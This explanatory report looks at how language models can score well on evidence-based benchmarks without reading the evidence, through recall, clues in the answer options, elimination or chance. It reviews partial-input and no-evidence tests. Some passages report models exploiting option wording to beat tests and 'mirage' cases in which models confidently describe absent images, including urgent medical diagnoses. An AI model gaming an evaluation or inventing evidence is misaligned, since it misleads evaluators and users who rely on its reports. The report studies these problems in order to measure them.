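# Telling Reading from Guessing in the Evaluation of Language Models

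## How a model can be right without reading

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of documents to produce text in reply to text. Researchers test and compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks test whether a model can work from material supplied with the question, such as an encyclopedia passage, a set of contracts, a table of measurements, the results of a web search or a photograph. This material is called the supplied evidence.

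A model can reach the right answer on such a benchmark without using the evidence, and people cannot tell from the score alone when this has happened. Yet they usually take a high score as a sign that the model found its answers in the evidence. Whether that inference is right matters because in practice people often give models documents that are new to everyone, such as this morning's laboratory results, and nothing the model learned earlier can replace reading them.

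### What an item contains and how graders score it

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*) is an early and influential benchmark. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, producing 107,785 question–answer pairs on 536 articles. Each item has a passage, a question and a reference answer, which is the answer in the benchmark's key. In SQuAD, the reference answer is always a stretch of words from the passage. Other benchmarks add a list of options to choose from.

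Grading means comparing the model's response with the reference answer. This is trivial when the model chooses from given options, but the wording of a free response can differ from the reference. Many evaluators therefore now grade free responses in two steps, as *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) does. A program first checks for an exact match. If it finds none, an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's response) decides whether the two answers mean the same, though such judges also make errors. Some questions in *MemoReason* ask for information that the document lacks. The right response to these is abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by replying that the evidence is not sufficient.

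Benchmark builders often tell the model to use only the evidence provided. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions such as "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." A grader who sees only the final answer cannot check whether the model complied.

From here on, this report uses an invented item as an example. Its passage reads: "Work on the Suez Canal began in April 1859. The first ships passed from sea to sea ten years later, in November." The question is "In which year did the Suez Canal open?", the options are 1859, 1869, 1896 and 1969, and the reference answer is 1869.

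### Routes to a correct answer

A model that reads the passage will connect "open" with the first ships passing from sea to sea, add ten to the year work began, and answer 1869. The passage contains neither the word "open" nor the number 1869. A model that only looks for a year near words from the question would answer 1859.

The canal is famous, though, and its opening date appears in many documents, so a model can answer from prior knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can recall without the supplied evidence. Benchmarks have allowed this from the start. The first sample question that Rajpurkar and colleagues print is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and most people could answer "gravity" before looking at the passage.

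The answer options can also reveal which one is correct. Of the three wrong years, 1859 and 1969 each differ from 1869 by one digit, and 1896 swaps its last two digits. Someone who had never heard of the canal could infer that the item's writer started from 1869 and altered it to make the other options. A model can also reach the right answer by ruling out the alternatives. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked an AI agent (a model that can run code and use tools) which gene identifies endothelial cells in a dataset from which they had deleted that gene, PECAM1. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still answered PECAM1 as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full marks.

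Finally, a model can pick at random. The average score from random picking is called the chance level. It is a quarter with four options, a half with yes/no questions, and close to zero when the model has to write a name or a number. Cheng and colleagues kept yes/no answers out of their recall test because a model can guess them.

A model can combine these routes in a single answer. Tighidet and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia excerpts, replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, and asked the same questions again. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models did worse, by as much as 15.7 points on one type of question. Their wrong answers were rarely the original ones, though they should often have been if the models were just reciting facts. Familiarity seems to help a model work through a passage even when it does not supply the answer.

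People often use "guessing" loosely for every route to an answer other than reading, but the word doesn't describe recall well. In everyday speech a guess is an answer without good grounds, and philosophers broadly agree that a correct guess is not knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* collects several statements of this view, including Marshall Swain's that "lucky guesses do not constitute factual knowledge". A model that learned the canal's opening date from hundreds of reliable documents has better grounds for its answer than a guesser does, and it would probably give the same right answer tomorrow to a differently worded question.

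A model can recall an answer that the passage doesn't support. If the sentence about the first ships is deleted, the remaining text doesn't establish the date as 1869, even if the model remembers it. This matters in a test of reading, though it wouldn't in a test of general knowledge. The two abilities can also differ widely. In the results of Cheng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same at answering from a supplied document (69.0% and 69.9%), but scored 76.4% and 30.7% on recall.

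### Correctness, support and evidence use

Correctness, support and evidence use are easy to confuse. An answer is correct if it agrees with the reference answer. It is supported if the supplied evidence establishes it, whether or not the model used that evidence. The model has used the evidence if its answer depends on it, so that relevant changes in the evidence change the answer.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test for whether a source supports a statement. A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". In one of their examples, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out, and the statement is that he was 25 at the time. The listener would agree after a little arithmetic. The test deliberately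 does not check whether the source is right, so a false statement can pass it.

An answer is unsupported if the evidence available to the model does not establish it, whether or not it is true. An unsupported answer that happens to be correct is a lucky answer. Luck here is relative to the evidence, so even a well-remembered fact counts as lucky if it is not in the passage.

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, scored correctness and support separately and got different totals. The model, Qwen3-32B, received small tables that each lacked one entry, which it could look up with a single tool call. In 64 cases, the answer depended on the missing entry. The model was correct in 54 of them but had support for its answer in only 43. In the other 21, it answered without the evidence it needed and was right in 11 and wrong in 10. Bronder had prepared two hidden versions of each table, one that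 made such an answer right and one that made it wrong, so chance should produce a nearly even split.

The canal item shows how the three properties come apart.

| What happens | Correct | Supported | Evidence use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model works out 1869 from the passage | yes | yes | yes |
| The model recalls 1869, and the passage plays no part | yes | yes | no |
| The model recalls 1869, and the sentence about the first ships is missing | yes | no | no |
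| The model picks 1859 because it is the only year in the passage | no | no | yes |
| The passage has "thirty-seven years later" by mistake, and the model works out 1896 | no | yes | yes |

The second row is difficult for evaluators because the answer looks right in every visible respect. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) describes this problem in models that cite their sources. In its example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document that contains this fact. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from its training and then found a document that agreed. Epistemologists make a similar distinction for people, between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief because of those reasons.

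### Why final answers cannot separate reading from guessing

A grader who has only a final answer and a key must give the same answer the same grade, however the model arrived at it. No scoring formula can distinguish between two models that give identical answers, because its inputs are the same for both.

Two invented models, A and B, answer ten items like the canal question. Both get the same eight right and give the same wrong answers to the other two. Model A has no prior knowledge of the subjects and misses any clues in the options. It reads all ten passages and misreads two. Model B ignores the passages. It recalls five answers, infers two from the options and picks at random on the other three, getting one right, about what chance predicts (3 × ¼ = 0.75). A score of 8 rules out random picking on all ten items, which would get 8 or more right only about once in 2,400 attempts, but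 it doesn't show whether a model relied on reading, recall or clues.

In practice, too, models can get equal scores when the text contains little evidence for their answers. In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge from interview transcripts whether a person had particular symptoms of depression. Each model got 52 of 87 judgements right, but not the same 52. All three were right on 42, and at least one was right on 64. The transcript contained enough evidence for the answer in only 8 of those 42 cases. This figure is an estimate, because a panel of language models judged what each transcript established. In the paper's example, a model's answer that a person has no sleep disturbance matches the clinical record, but the interview never touched on sleep.

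One remedy is to ask the model for more output, such as citations or its reasoning, but citations help less than one might hope. Wallat and colleagues copied short phrases from a model's answers into other passages that did not support them, and the model then cited those passages in up to 57% of cases. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) used tighter controls and a much smaller model, and found a rate of roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Four copied words were enough to move a citation for the actor who played the Joker from an article on Heath Ledger to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The citation followed surface wording, which makes it weak evidence of where the answer came from, although the test does not show the answer's actual source.

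Zhang and Li prove that no grader can certify from a single run and the answer key that an agent used the evidence, even when the run includes the agent's reasoning and tool calls. For any run, there could be two agents that both produce it on the original evidence but respond differently when someone edits the evidence to favour another option. One switches to the new option, while the other keeps the old one. Only the first agent's answer depends on the evidence, but an evaluator who sees only the original run must reach the same verdict on both. The proof rules out only certainty, so a written trace can still be informative. In the PECAM1 run, the agent's own remarks revealed how it had reached its answer.

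The other remedy is to run the model again with part of the item removed, whether passage, question, options or image. This is called a partial-input test. The no-evidence score is the score on the same questions without the supplied evidence. Without the passages, Model A falls to the chance level, about 2.5 of 10. Model B keeps its seven correct answers and can expect another 0.75 from random picks, for 7.75. The passages therefore added 5.5 correct answers to A's score and almost none to B's. Xia (2026) makes the same point in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* with two hypothetical systems. Both score 0.60 with evidence, but without it one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. Xia builds a four-condition protocol around such comparisons.

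Real benchmarks fall at both ends of this range. On questions about Mexican regulations, the models in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) answered 16–36% correctly without the evidence and 97–100% with it, so recall cannot explain their high scores. On 18 biology questions that came with data on individual cells, the Claude agents that Zhang and Li tested answered 83% correctly without the data and 95% with it. The difference is presumably because the biology, unlike the regulations, is common textbook material.

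Removing the passages can make a model that reads look like one that does not. Suppose Model C knows most of the answers but defers to the passage whenever it has one. Without the passages, it would do as well as B. To tell B from C, evaluators have to change the evidence. If "thirty-seven years later" replaces "ten years later", C answers 1896 and B still answers 1869. Zhang and Li also ran tests of this kind. They counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when they withdrew the evidence and followed the evidence when they reversed it. The Claude agents scored 41% by that standard. This is far below 95% but well above the 12 points that the data added to their accuracy, so some of the answers that the agents could have given from memory did depend on the data, as C's do.

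Reading and grading also both require matching by meaning, which is harder than matching by wording. To answer the canal question, a model has to see that ships passing from sea to sea means the canal is open. The grader has to match the reply "ten years after work began" to a key that contains only "1869".

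## What the question and answer options give away

Researchers ran partial-input tests on people long before they ran them on language models. They removed the passages from reading tests and counted how many questions students could still answer correctly. They used the term "passage dependence" for the degree to which a correct answer depends on having read the passage. The students had almost certainly not memorized the passages, which no one can assume of a language model, so their correct answers came from general knowledge, luck or the wording of the questions and answer options.

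### Reading tests without the passages

The largest study is Tuinman's, from 1973–74, which Liang (2019) describes in *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension Component*. Tuinman gave five standardized tests to 9,451 pupils in grades 4 to 6, with and without the passages. The chance level was 25%, but pupils without passages averaged between 32% and 50%, depending on the test. Tuinman also proposed an index for finding weak items:

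passage dependence = 1 − (share correct without the passage ÷ share correct with it)

If 80% of pupils answer an item correctly with the passage and 40% without it, the index is 0.5. If the passage makes no difference, the index is 0. It stays below 1 even for a flawless four-option item, because a quarter of the pupils without the passage will guess correctly. If 80% answer correctly with the passage, the highest value to expect is about 0.69.

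Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) studied the SAT, the American college entrance exam, in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*. In two experiments with 197 college students, those who didn't see the passages still scored well above chance. Among them, students with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and the questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. Katz and colleagues concluded that scores on the reading task depend substantially on things other than understanding the passages.

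The SAT's makers then checked questions for a revised exam. Education Week (1994) reported that 350 high school juniors without passages beat chance but did worse than students who had them, by as much as 21 percentage points on some items. In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) asked the students how they had chosen their answers. Most often, they had picked answers that fitted the other questions about the same passage, or had worked out the passage's main theme from all the questions and options together. These strategies also succeeded more often than others. One question can give away the answer to another. For example, if the canal item came with a second question, "Why did the canal's opening in 1869 disappoint investors?", students could find the year without the passage.

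Schroeder and Tiffin-Richards (2014), in *Kognitive Verarbeitung von Leseverständnisitems mit und ohne Text*, measured separately how much the questions and the options give away. They tested 366 pupils in Berlin on sets of 35 four-option items, where chance predicts 8.75 correct answers. Pupils averaged 16.8 correct with the passages, questions and options, 12.0 without the passages, and 9.4 with only the options. Most of their gain over chance without the passages therefore came from the questions. The options alone added less than one correct answer to the score expected by chance, and in another study that Liang describes, 764 fourth graders who saw only the options never scored above chance.

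Researchers disagree about whether such results discredit a test. Katz and colleagues thought they did, but a pupil needs some reading skill even to reconstruct a passage from its questions. Schroeder and Tiffin-Richards therefore also measured verbal intelligence and some skills specific to reading, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Verbal intelligence and the reading skills both predicted scores, with or without the passages. They concluded that a reading test without its texts still measures reading, though not very well. When pupils saw only the answer options, the test hardly measured anything stable. Their scores in two sessions about a week apart correlated at 0.03, compared with 0.56 for the complete test.

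Still, questions that can be answered without the passage can hide the reading problems a test is meant to find. Liang recounts a study by Keenan and Betjemann of the Gray Oral Reading Test, in which undergraduates without the passages beat chance on 86% of the questions. Children with a reading disability did worse than other children only on the questions that required the passage.

### Models with parts of the item missing

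In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) applied this kind of check to five popular machine-reading benchmarks: bAbI (20 sets of very short artificial stories, each for one kind of reasoning), SQuAD, the Children's Book Test or CBT (stories with a word missing), and CNN and Who-did-What (news texts with a name missing). They trained some models on questions without passages and others on passages without questions. Both kinds of model often did surprisingly well.

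Models that weren't given the question scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks, and sometimes matched the model given the full input. The matches are stronger evidence than the count of 14, because some bAbI tasks consist of yes/no questions, where chance accuracy is 50%. Each CBT passage has 20 sentences, but a model needed only the last one. SQuAD and CNN seemed better constructed.

These models could learn a benchmark's quirks from a whole training set, but a large language model can do something similar with a handful of examples. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four models only the answer options from three benchmarks: ARC (school science questions), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a short text). The prompts contained 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12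 combinations of model and benchmark, the model significantly beat the majority baseline, the score from always choosing the letter most often correct. The largest gain was 33 points, by LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag.

ARC and MMLU have no passages, so they test knowledge more than reading. *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* (2025) applied the same idea to multiple-choice reading comprehension, where an item is supposed to require both a passage and a question. It gave commercial models only the answer options, without any solved examples, and the models beat the majority baseline on all five benchmarks.

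To investigate where this accuracy came from, the researchers had models follow two explicit procedures. In one, the model discarded wrong options step by step. In the other, it inferred a passage that would justify one of the options. Both came close to the accuracy of simply asking for an answer, which the researchers took as a sign of genuine reasoning. The result suggests reasoning but doesn't establish it, because two methods can reach the same accuracy by getting different items right. A model that appears to reason its way to an option may also still be relying on how the option is worded.

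### How options reveal the answer

A single option can contain clues to whether it is right. Crowdworkers who have to invent many wrong answers reuse stock phrases, and *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) gives the word "not" as an example. In the same paper, a model trained on the options alone had trouble with the Regents exams, New York's state school exams, so multiple-choice tests don't have to have this problem. *Possible Stories* (2022) found 421 words or word pieces, including "enjoy" and "life", that had a statistically significant association with an option being right or wrong in CosmosQA, a crowdsourced reading benchmark.

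Simple methods can exploit such clues. One analysis of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, found that a decision tree (a short list of yes/no rules) could choose the right answer almost 80% of the time without using the question.

*Possible Stories* reduced the problem by having crowdworkers write several questions for the same set of options. If an option is right for one question and wrong for another, its wording can't mark it as the right answer. Models that saw only the options did worse on this benchmark than on the others in the comparison.

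Length and style can also set the correct option apart. HellaSwag is an extreme case, because its correct endings come from real texts and an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones (distractors). In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 items in the public validation set. It found ungrammatical distractors in 39% of the items and ungrammatical correct endings in 6%. It found nonsensical distractors in 85% and nonsensical correct endings in 1.5%. Having three distractors for each correct ending explains only part of these gaps. A small Llama model was also more accurate when the correct ending was the longest (72%) than when a distractor was (59%).

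Distractors can be implausible even when they are well written. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) gives the example "Mina's sister's name is", with the options Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. A reader can rule out David without the story, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from a quarter to a third. A second such distractor would raise it to a half.

Other clues appear only when the options are compared. Balepur and colleagues mention a mathematics question whose options are three odd numbers and one even number, which makes the even one stand out. In the canal item, the right answer, 1869, stands out because it most resembles the others. If we count the digits each option shares in the same position with the other three, 1869 has eight matches, 1859 seven, 1969 six and 1896 five.

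To test how much models gain from comparing options, Balepur and colleagues also showed them one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. They scored the answers as if the model then chose at random among the options it had accepted. Accepting the right option and one other scored a half, accepting only wrong options scored zero, and rejecting all four scored a quarter. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were probably using relations among the options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models tested did better with one ending at a time, which fits the evidence that many of its distractors can be recognized as wrong on their own.

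A more sophisticated strategy is to reconstruct the question from the options and then answer it. When Balepur and colleagues asked models to do this in two steps, accuracy was similar to answering from the options directly. They examined 43 ARC items on which LLaMA-2 had chosen the right option and had written a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original. A model can also reconstruct the wrong question. If it sees only the options 1859, 1869, 1896 and 1969, it may well guess that the question is about the Moon landing.

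Memorization could also explain these results, since the models may have seen the benchmarks in training. Balepur and colleagues tested this by showing models a question with four identical copies of the correct answer, four blank options, or no options, and asking for the letter of the correct answer. Only a model that had memorized the answer key could do this, and almost none beat the majority baseline. This rules out memorization of the letters but not of the answer text, because a model that remembered only the text of the right option would fail this test and still do well when shown the options alone.

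### Working backwards from the options

Options help in another way when the model also has the question. To solve x³ − 6x = 9 from scratch, a model needs some algebra. If the options are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it can try each one and find that only 3 works. The model has checked its answer, so it isn't guessing, but the item no longer tests whether it can solve the equation from scratch, as it was meant to.

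Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, studied how much this matters. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, mostly without passages, and compared multiple-choice questions with free-form versions of the same questions. Some gain from the options is unavoidable, because a model that doesn't know the answer can still pick at random. With k options, a model whose free-form accuracy is F should therefore score F + (1 − F)/k if it picks at random whenever it doesn't know the answer. Raman and colleagues call any accuracy above that level exploitation:

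E = M − [F + (1 − F)/k]

Here M is the accuracy when the model sees the options before it reasons. A model with 60% free-form accuracy should reach 70% on four-option questions. If it scores 90%, E is 20 points.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the answer options than without them. The difference was even larger for reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o3 had less room to improve because it already answered 77% correctly without the options. Nearly every model scored higher than random picking could explain.

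Much of the benefit of seeing the options must have come from using them together with the question. A harmless cause, in which the model works out a slightly wrong answer and picks the nearest option, accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. The options alone don't explain the gap either, since Qwen3 32B, the best model at answering without the question, was only 13 points above chance.

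Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". In a quarter of four-option questions, this replaced the right answer, so a model could no longer assume that the answer was listed. Most reasoning models lost 2 to 15 points of accuracy when they first answered freely and then reconsidered with the altered options. But when reasoning models saw the options without the question, they chose the new one 56% of the time, often on the grounds that there might be a trick.

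Writing harder distractors was less effective. MMLU-Pro is a version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four and without the questions that most models found easy. Its options helped most models less than MMLU's did. But after correcting for the number of options, the options in MMLU-Pro helped reasoning models more than those in MMLU helped other models.

### What a partial-input score proves

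A model that can answer from part of an item may still use the rest when given the whole item, as Model C did with its passages. Srikanth and Rudinger made this point about language models in 2022, and it holds for people too. A student who can guess a missing passage's theme from the questions will presumably still read the passage when it is provided.

Chizhov and colleagues came closer to testing how models answer the complete item. They compared each model's choices on HellaSwag with and without the text that the endings were supposed to continue. On average, 68% of the choices stayed the same, and the pattern was similar when they replaced the text with the meaningless filler "Lorem ipsum dolor...". They concluded that the text plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases.

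That conclusion is too strong for the larger models. Two accurate runs will often agree, whatever the reason for their accuracy. Qwen 2.5 32B got 92% of items right with the text and 70% without it when it chose from a numbered list of endings. If the two runs were statistically independent, both would be right on 64% of items (0.92 × 0.70) and would make the same mistake on about 1%, for 65% agreement. They actually agreed on 70%, which is close enough to the expected level to be little evidence of whether the model used the text. The model was right only with the text on 25% of items, which is more informative.

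The answers of the small model Pythia 1B, however, seem to have depended mainly on the endings themselves. Chizhov and colleagues counted the ending to which it gave the highest probability as its answer. It got 46% right with the text and 37% without, so the answers from two independent runs would have matched on about 28% of items. They matched on 71%, and in more than half of these matches the model made the same mistake both times.

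Feng and colleagues warned in 2019 that a low partial-input score does not prove a benchmark free of shortcuts, because a shortcut may need two parts of the item at once. Suppose that in some benchmark the correct year always appears in the passage and the three wrong years never do. Without the passage, a model that doesn't know the answers scores at chance, and without the options, it has no list of years to look for in the passage. Neither test reveals the shortcut, but a program that searches the passage for each option will get every item right without understanding the text.

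The model may also be too weak to find the clues. When Raman and colleagues gave models only the answer options, the worst reasoning model scored higher than the best non-reasoning model. A benchmark that seemed free of clues when its builders tested it with an older model may therefore contain clues that a newer model can find.

Filtering has a related problem when the same models are used to choose the items and then tested on them. Chizhov and colleagues cut HellaSwag down to 1,525 items, which they call GoldenSwag, partly by removing every item that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without the text. The smaller models scored below chance on the remaining items without the text, but low scores were partly guaranteed because these models' answers had been used to choose the items. Measuring how many clues are left requires a model that was not used in the filtering.

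Finally, some questions can only be answered by comparing the options, so using them is not always a shortcut. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) discusses the ARC question "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" A puppy is the right answer if the alternatives are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they include a horse. By GPT-4o's classification, 21% of the questions in ARC's easy set and 31% in its challenge set need this kind of comparison. Many evaluators had scored each option separately, without showing the model the others. When Borchmann showed all the options together, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on the challenge set rose from 64% to 93%.

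Borchmann sees this as removing an unfair obstacle, although he concedes that showing the options together might make patterns in them easier to exploit. His argument doesn't explain the gap that Raman and colleagues found, because they had filtered out questions with phrases such as "which of the following" before comparing formats. For the remaining questions, they recommend letting the model reason before it sees the options. Another remedy is to drop the options and compare the model's own answer with the reference answer. Neither remedy works for the question about mass, which can't be answered without the list of animals.

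## What models score when the evidence is withheld

In a no-evidence run, the evaluator removes the passage or image but keeps the wording of the questions and the grading the same. However, the questions and instructions usually mention the missing evidence. If the canal question comes with the instruction "Answer using only the passage", a model may answer 1869 anyway, or it may reply that the passage is missing. Most users would prefer the second reply, but the grader marks it wrong because the key contains only 1869. A no-evidence score can therefore be low either because the model couldn't guess the answers or because it declined to try. Evaluators can discourage declining by telling the model that the evidence is missing and asking for a guess, but this changes the prompt as well as the evidence.

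Some older models mostly declined to answer. In *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5 answered questions from CLEVR, a benchmark about scenes of simple geometric shapes. Without details of the scene, it usually replied that it needed more information, so the researchers made it choose a one-word answer from a list. It then scored 36.85%, against a chance level of 36.86%. That chance level is an average across question types, from 50% for yes/no questions to 10% for counting questions.

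### Describing images that don't exist

Newer models are less likely to point out that something is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested 2025 models that accept both images and text, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It defines a "mirage" as a confident description of an image that nobody supplied.

Their test set, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions about absent images, ten in each of 20 categories. One is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question with no image and no further instructions. GPT-5 judged whether the response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage. The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

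The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported the number BYR 3342 on a Texas licence plate and exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. It answered with diseases more often than with normal findings, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment.

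The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. Most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time when the prompt included a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. The instruction is meant to keep models close to the evidence, but it made them less likely to report that there was none. Stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rate. In the companies' own chat applications, the models detected missing images more often, but not when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

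These rates also depend on the judge's definition of a mirage, which covers any answer without a caveat, even one that contains no invented description. This makes little difference for long answers, but *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses nearly the same judging question after telling models to answer directly, without explanation. There, a bare "yes" would count as a mirage. Rates measured with different prompts are therefore hard to compare.

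Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to training. A model in training receives an image V and a question Q, and its loss is lower when it gives the correct answer A a higher probability. The lowest average loss it can reach is H(A | Q, V) if it uses the image and H(A | Q) if it ignores it. H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer remains. The cost of ignoring the image is therefore

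H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side, the conditional mutual information, is how much the image reveals about the answer to someone who already has the question. For a type of yes/no question that the image always settles, ignoring the image raises the loss by 1 bit per question if half the answers are "yes". If 99% are "yes", the loss rises by only 0.08 bits, so training does little to discourage ignoring the image. Ahmed and colleagues add that the training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to them. They suggest that in those cases it answers as if it had the most likely image for the question.

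This shows that models can ignore images with little loss of accuracy on some questions, but not that they generally do. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

Models can also learn to decline. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models on extra examples in which the image was blank or wrong and the correct response was to say so. On new questions with blank or wrong images, the mirage rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, depending on the model. However, the trained models sometimes declined when the image was fine, and in four training runs of one model they did so for 4–25% of valid images. A model trained this way would presumably score close to zero in a no-evidence run, even if it could have guessed many of the answers.

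### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. Three benchmarks were medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical expertise). The other three were MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, and two video benchmarks. The prompts were the same in both runs, so the models still received instructions such as "You are given a radiology image" even when no image was supplied.

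For each model and benchmark, the researchers divided accuracy without images by accuracy with them. Each model kept 70–80% of its normal accuracy on average across the six benchmarks. The average across the four models ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. The OpenAI model used high reasoning effort with images but medium effort without them, because high effort sometimes sent it into endless loops. In spot checks, the researchers found that this made no significant difference, and any effect it did have probably lowered the score without images.

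Asadi and colleagues also report that in every case the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that the images added. This is less striking than it sounds, because it only requires accuracy without images to be more than half the accuracy with them. VQA-RAD consists of yes/no questions, so random guessing gets 50% right. A model that could only guess at random without the images would therefore meet this condition unless it answered every question correctly with them.

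The claim also conflicts with other numbers in the same paper. In the runs used to filter the benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 32.1%. With images it scored 68.8%, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them. On both benchmarks, the images added more points than the model scored without them. The general finding still holds, since 32% is above chance, but Gemini 3 Pro seems to have depended on the images more than the headline claim suggests.

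The most extreme result comes from a model that cannot process images. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 question–answer pairs from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out test questions, it outperformed every frontier model in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Qwen released the base model about nine months before the benchmark appeared, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test questions beforehand.

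However, the model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source as the test, and the radiologists hadn't. Kaushik and Lipton's models learned the quirks of text benchmarks in the same way. The result is strong evidence that the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options reveals many answers. It is much weaker evidence about how ordinary models reach their scores on ReXVQA, because they may not have learned the patterns in that wording.

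### Correcting for chance

Dividing one accuracy by another overstates how much a model can do without the evidence, because both include lucky picks. A simple correction, which is this report's own arithmetic, runs Raman and colleagues' formula for random picking in reverse. If a model works out a share K of the answers and picks at random on the rest, its score s and the chance level c give K = (s − c)/(1 − c). If s₀ is the score without the evidence and s₁ the score with it, the ratio of the two K values is

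(s₀ − c)/(s₁ − c)

GPT-5.1 answered 456 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 43.8%, and scored 61.5% with them, an uncorrected ratio of 0.71. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance level as 22.0% rather than 20%, presumably because some items have fewer than the maximum of five options. The corrected ratio is then (43.8 − 22.0)/(61.5 − 22.0) = 0.55. A chance level of 20% would give 0.57.

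The table applies the same correction to two other models that Asadi and colleagues tested, and to OpenAI's older o1, which Burgess and colleagues tested with a different prompt.

| Model on MicroVQA | Without images | With images | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
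| o1 | 49.2% | 52.8% | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The correction matters most for Gemini 3 Pro, whose ratio falls by more than half, but it is only approximate. A model that rules out two options and picks among the rest will beat chance without working out the answer, and a model that is misled by well-written distractors can score below chance. Declined answers also lower s₀, and the formula counts them as wrong picks. If Gemini 3 Pro declined more often than the other models, its low ratio is partly due to those declined answers.

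The ratio also depends on how well a model uses images. It is high for o1 partly because o1 gained only 3.6 points from seeing them. A high ratio may therefore mean that the questions are too easy to answer without the image, or that the model is bad at the part of the task that needs it. Normalized gain helps separate these explanations by measuring how much of the possible improvement the model achieves when it is given the evidence.

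Burgess and colleagues tried to make their questions depend on the images. They first had a language model turn experts' questions into multiple-choice items, but GPT-4o answered 93% of these correctly without the images. They then built a loop in which one model answered each question and explained its strategy, and another rewrote the question to block that strategy. This cut o1's accuracy with images from 81.6% to 52.8%. The options still contained clues to the answers, since o1 scored 37.7% when given only the options.

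They give several reasons why the benchmark still tests vision. One is that a question can require an image even if people can often guess the answer. Someone who hasn't seen a photo can guess that the grass in it is green, but it might be brown. It's fair to say that only the photo establishes the colour, but if a model answers "green", an evaluator still learns little about whether it used the photo.

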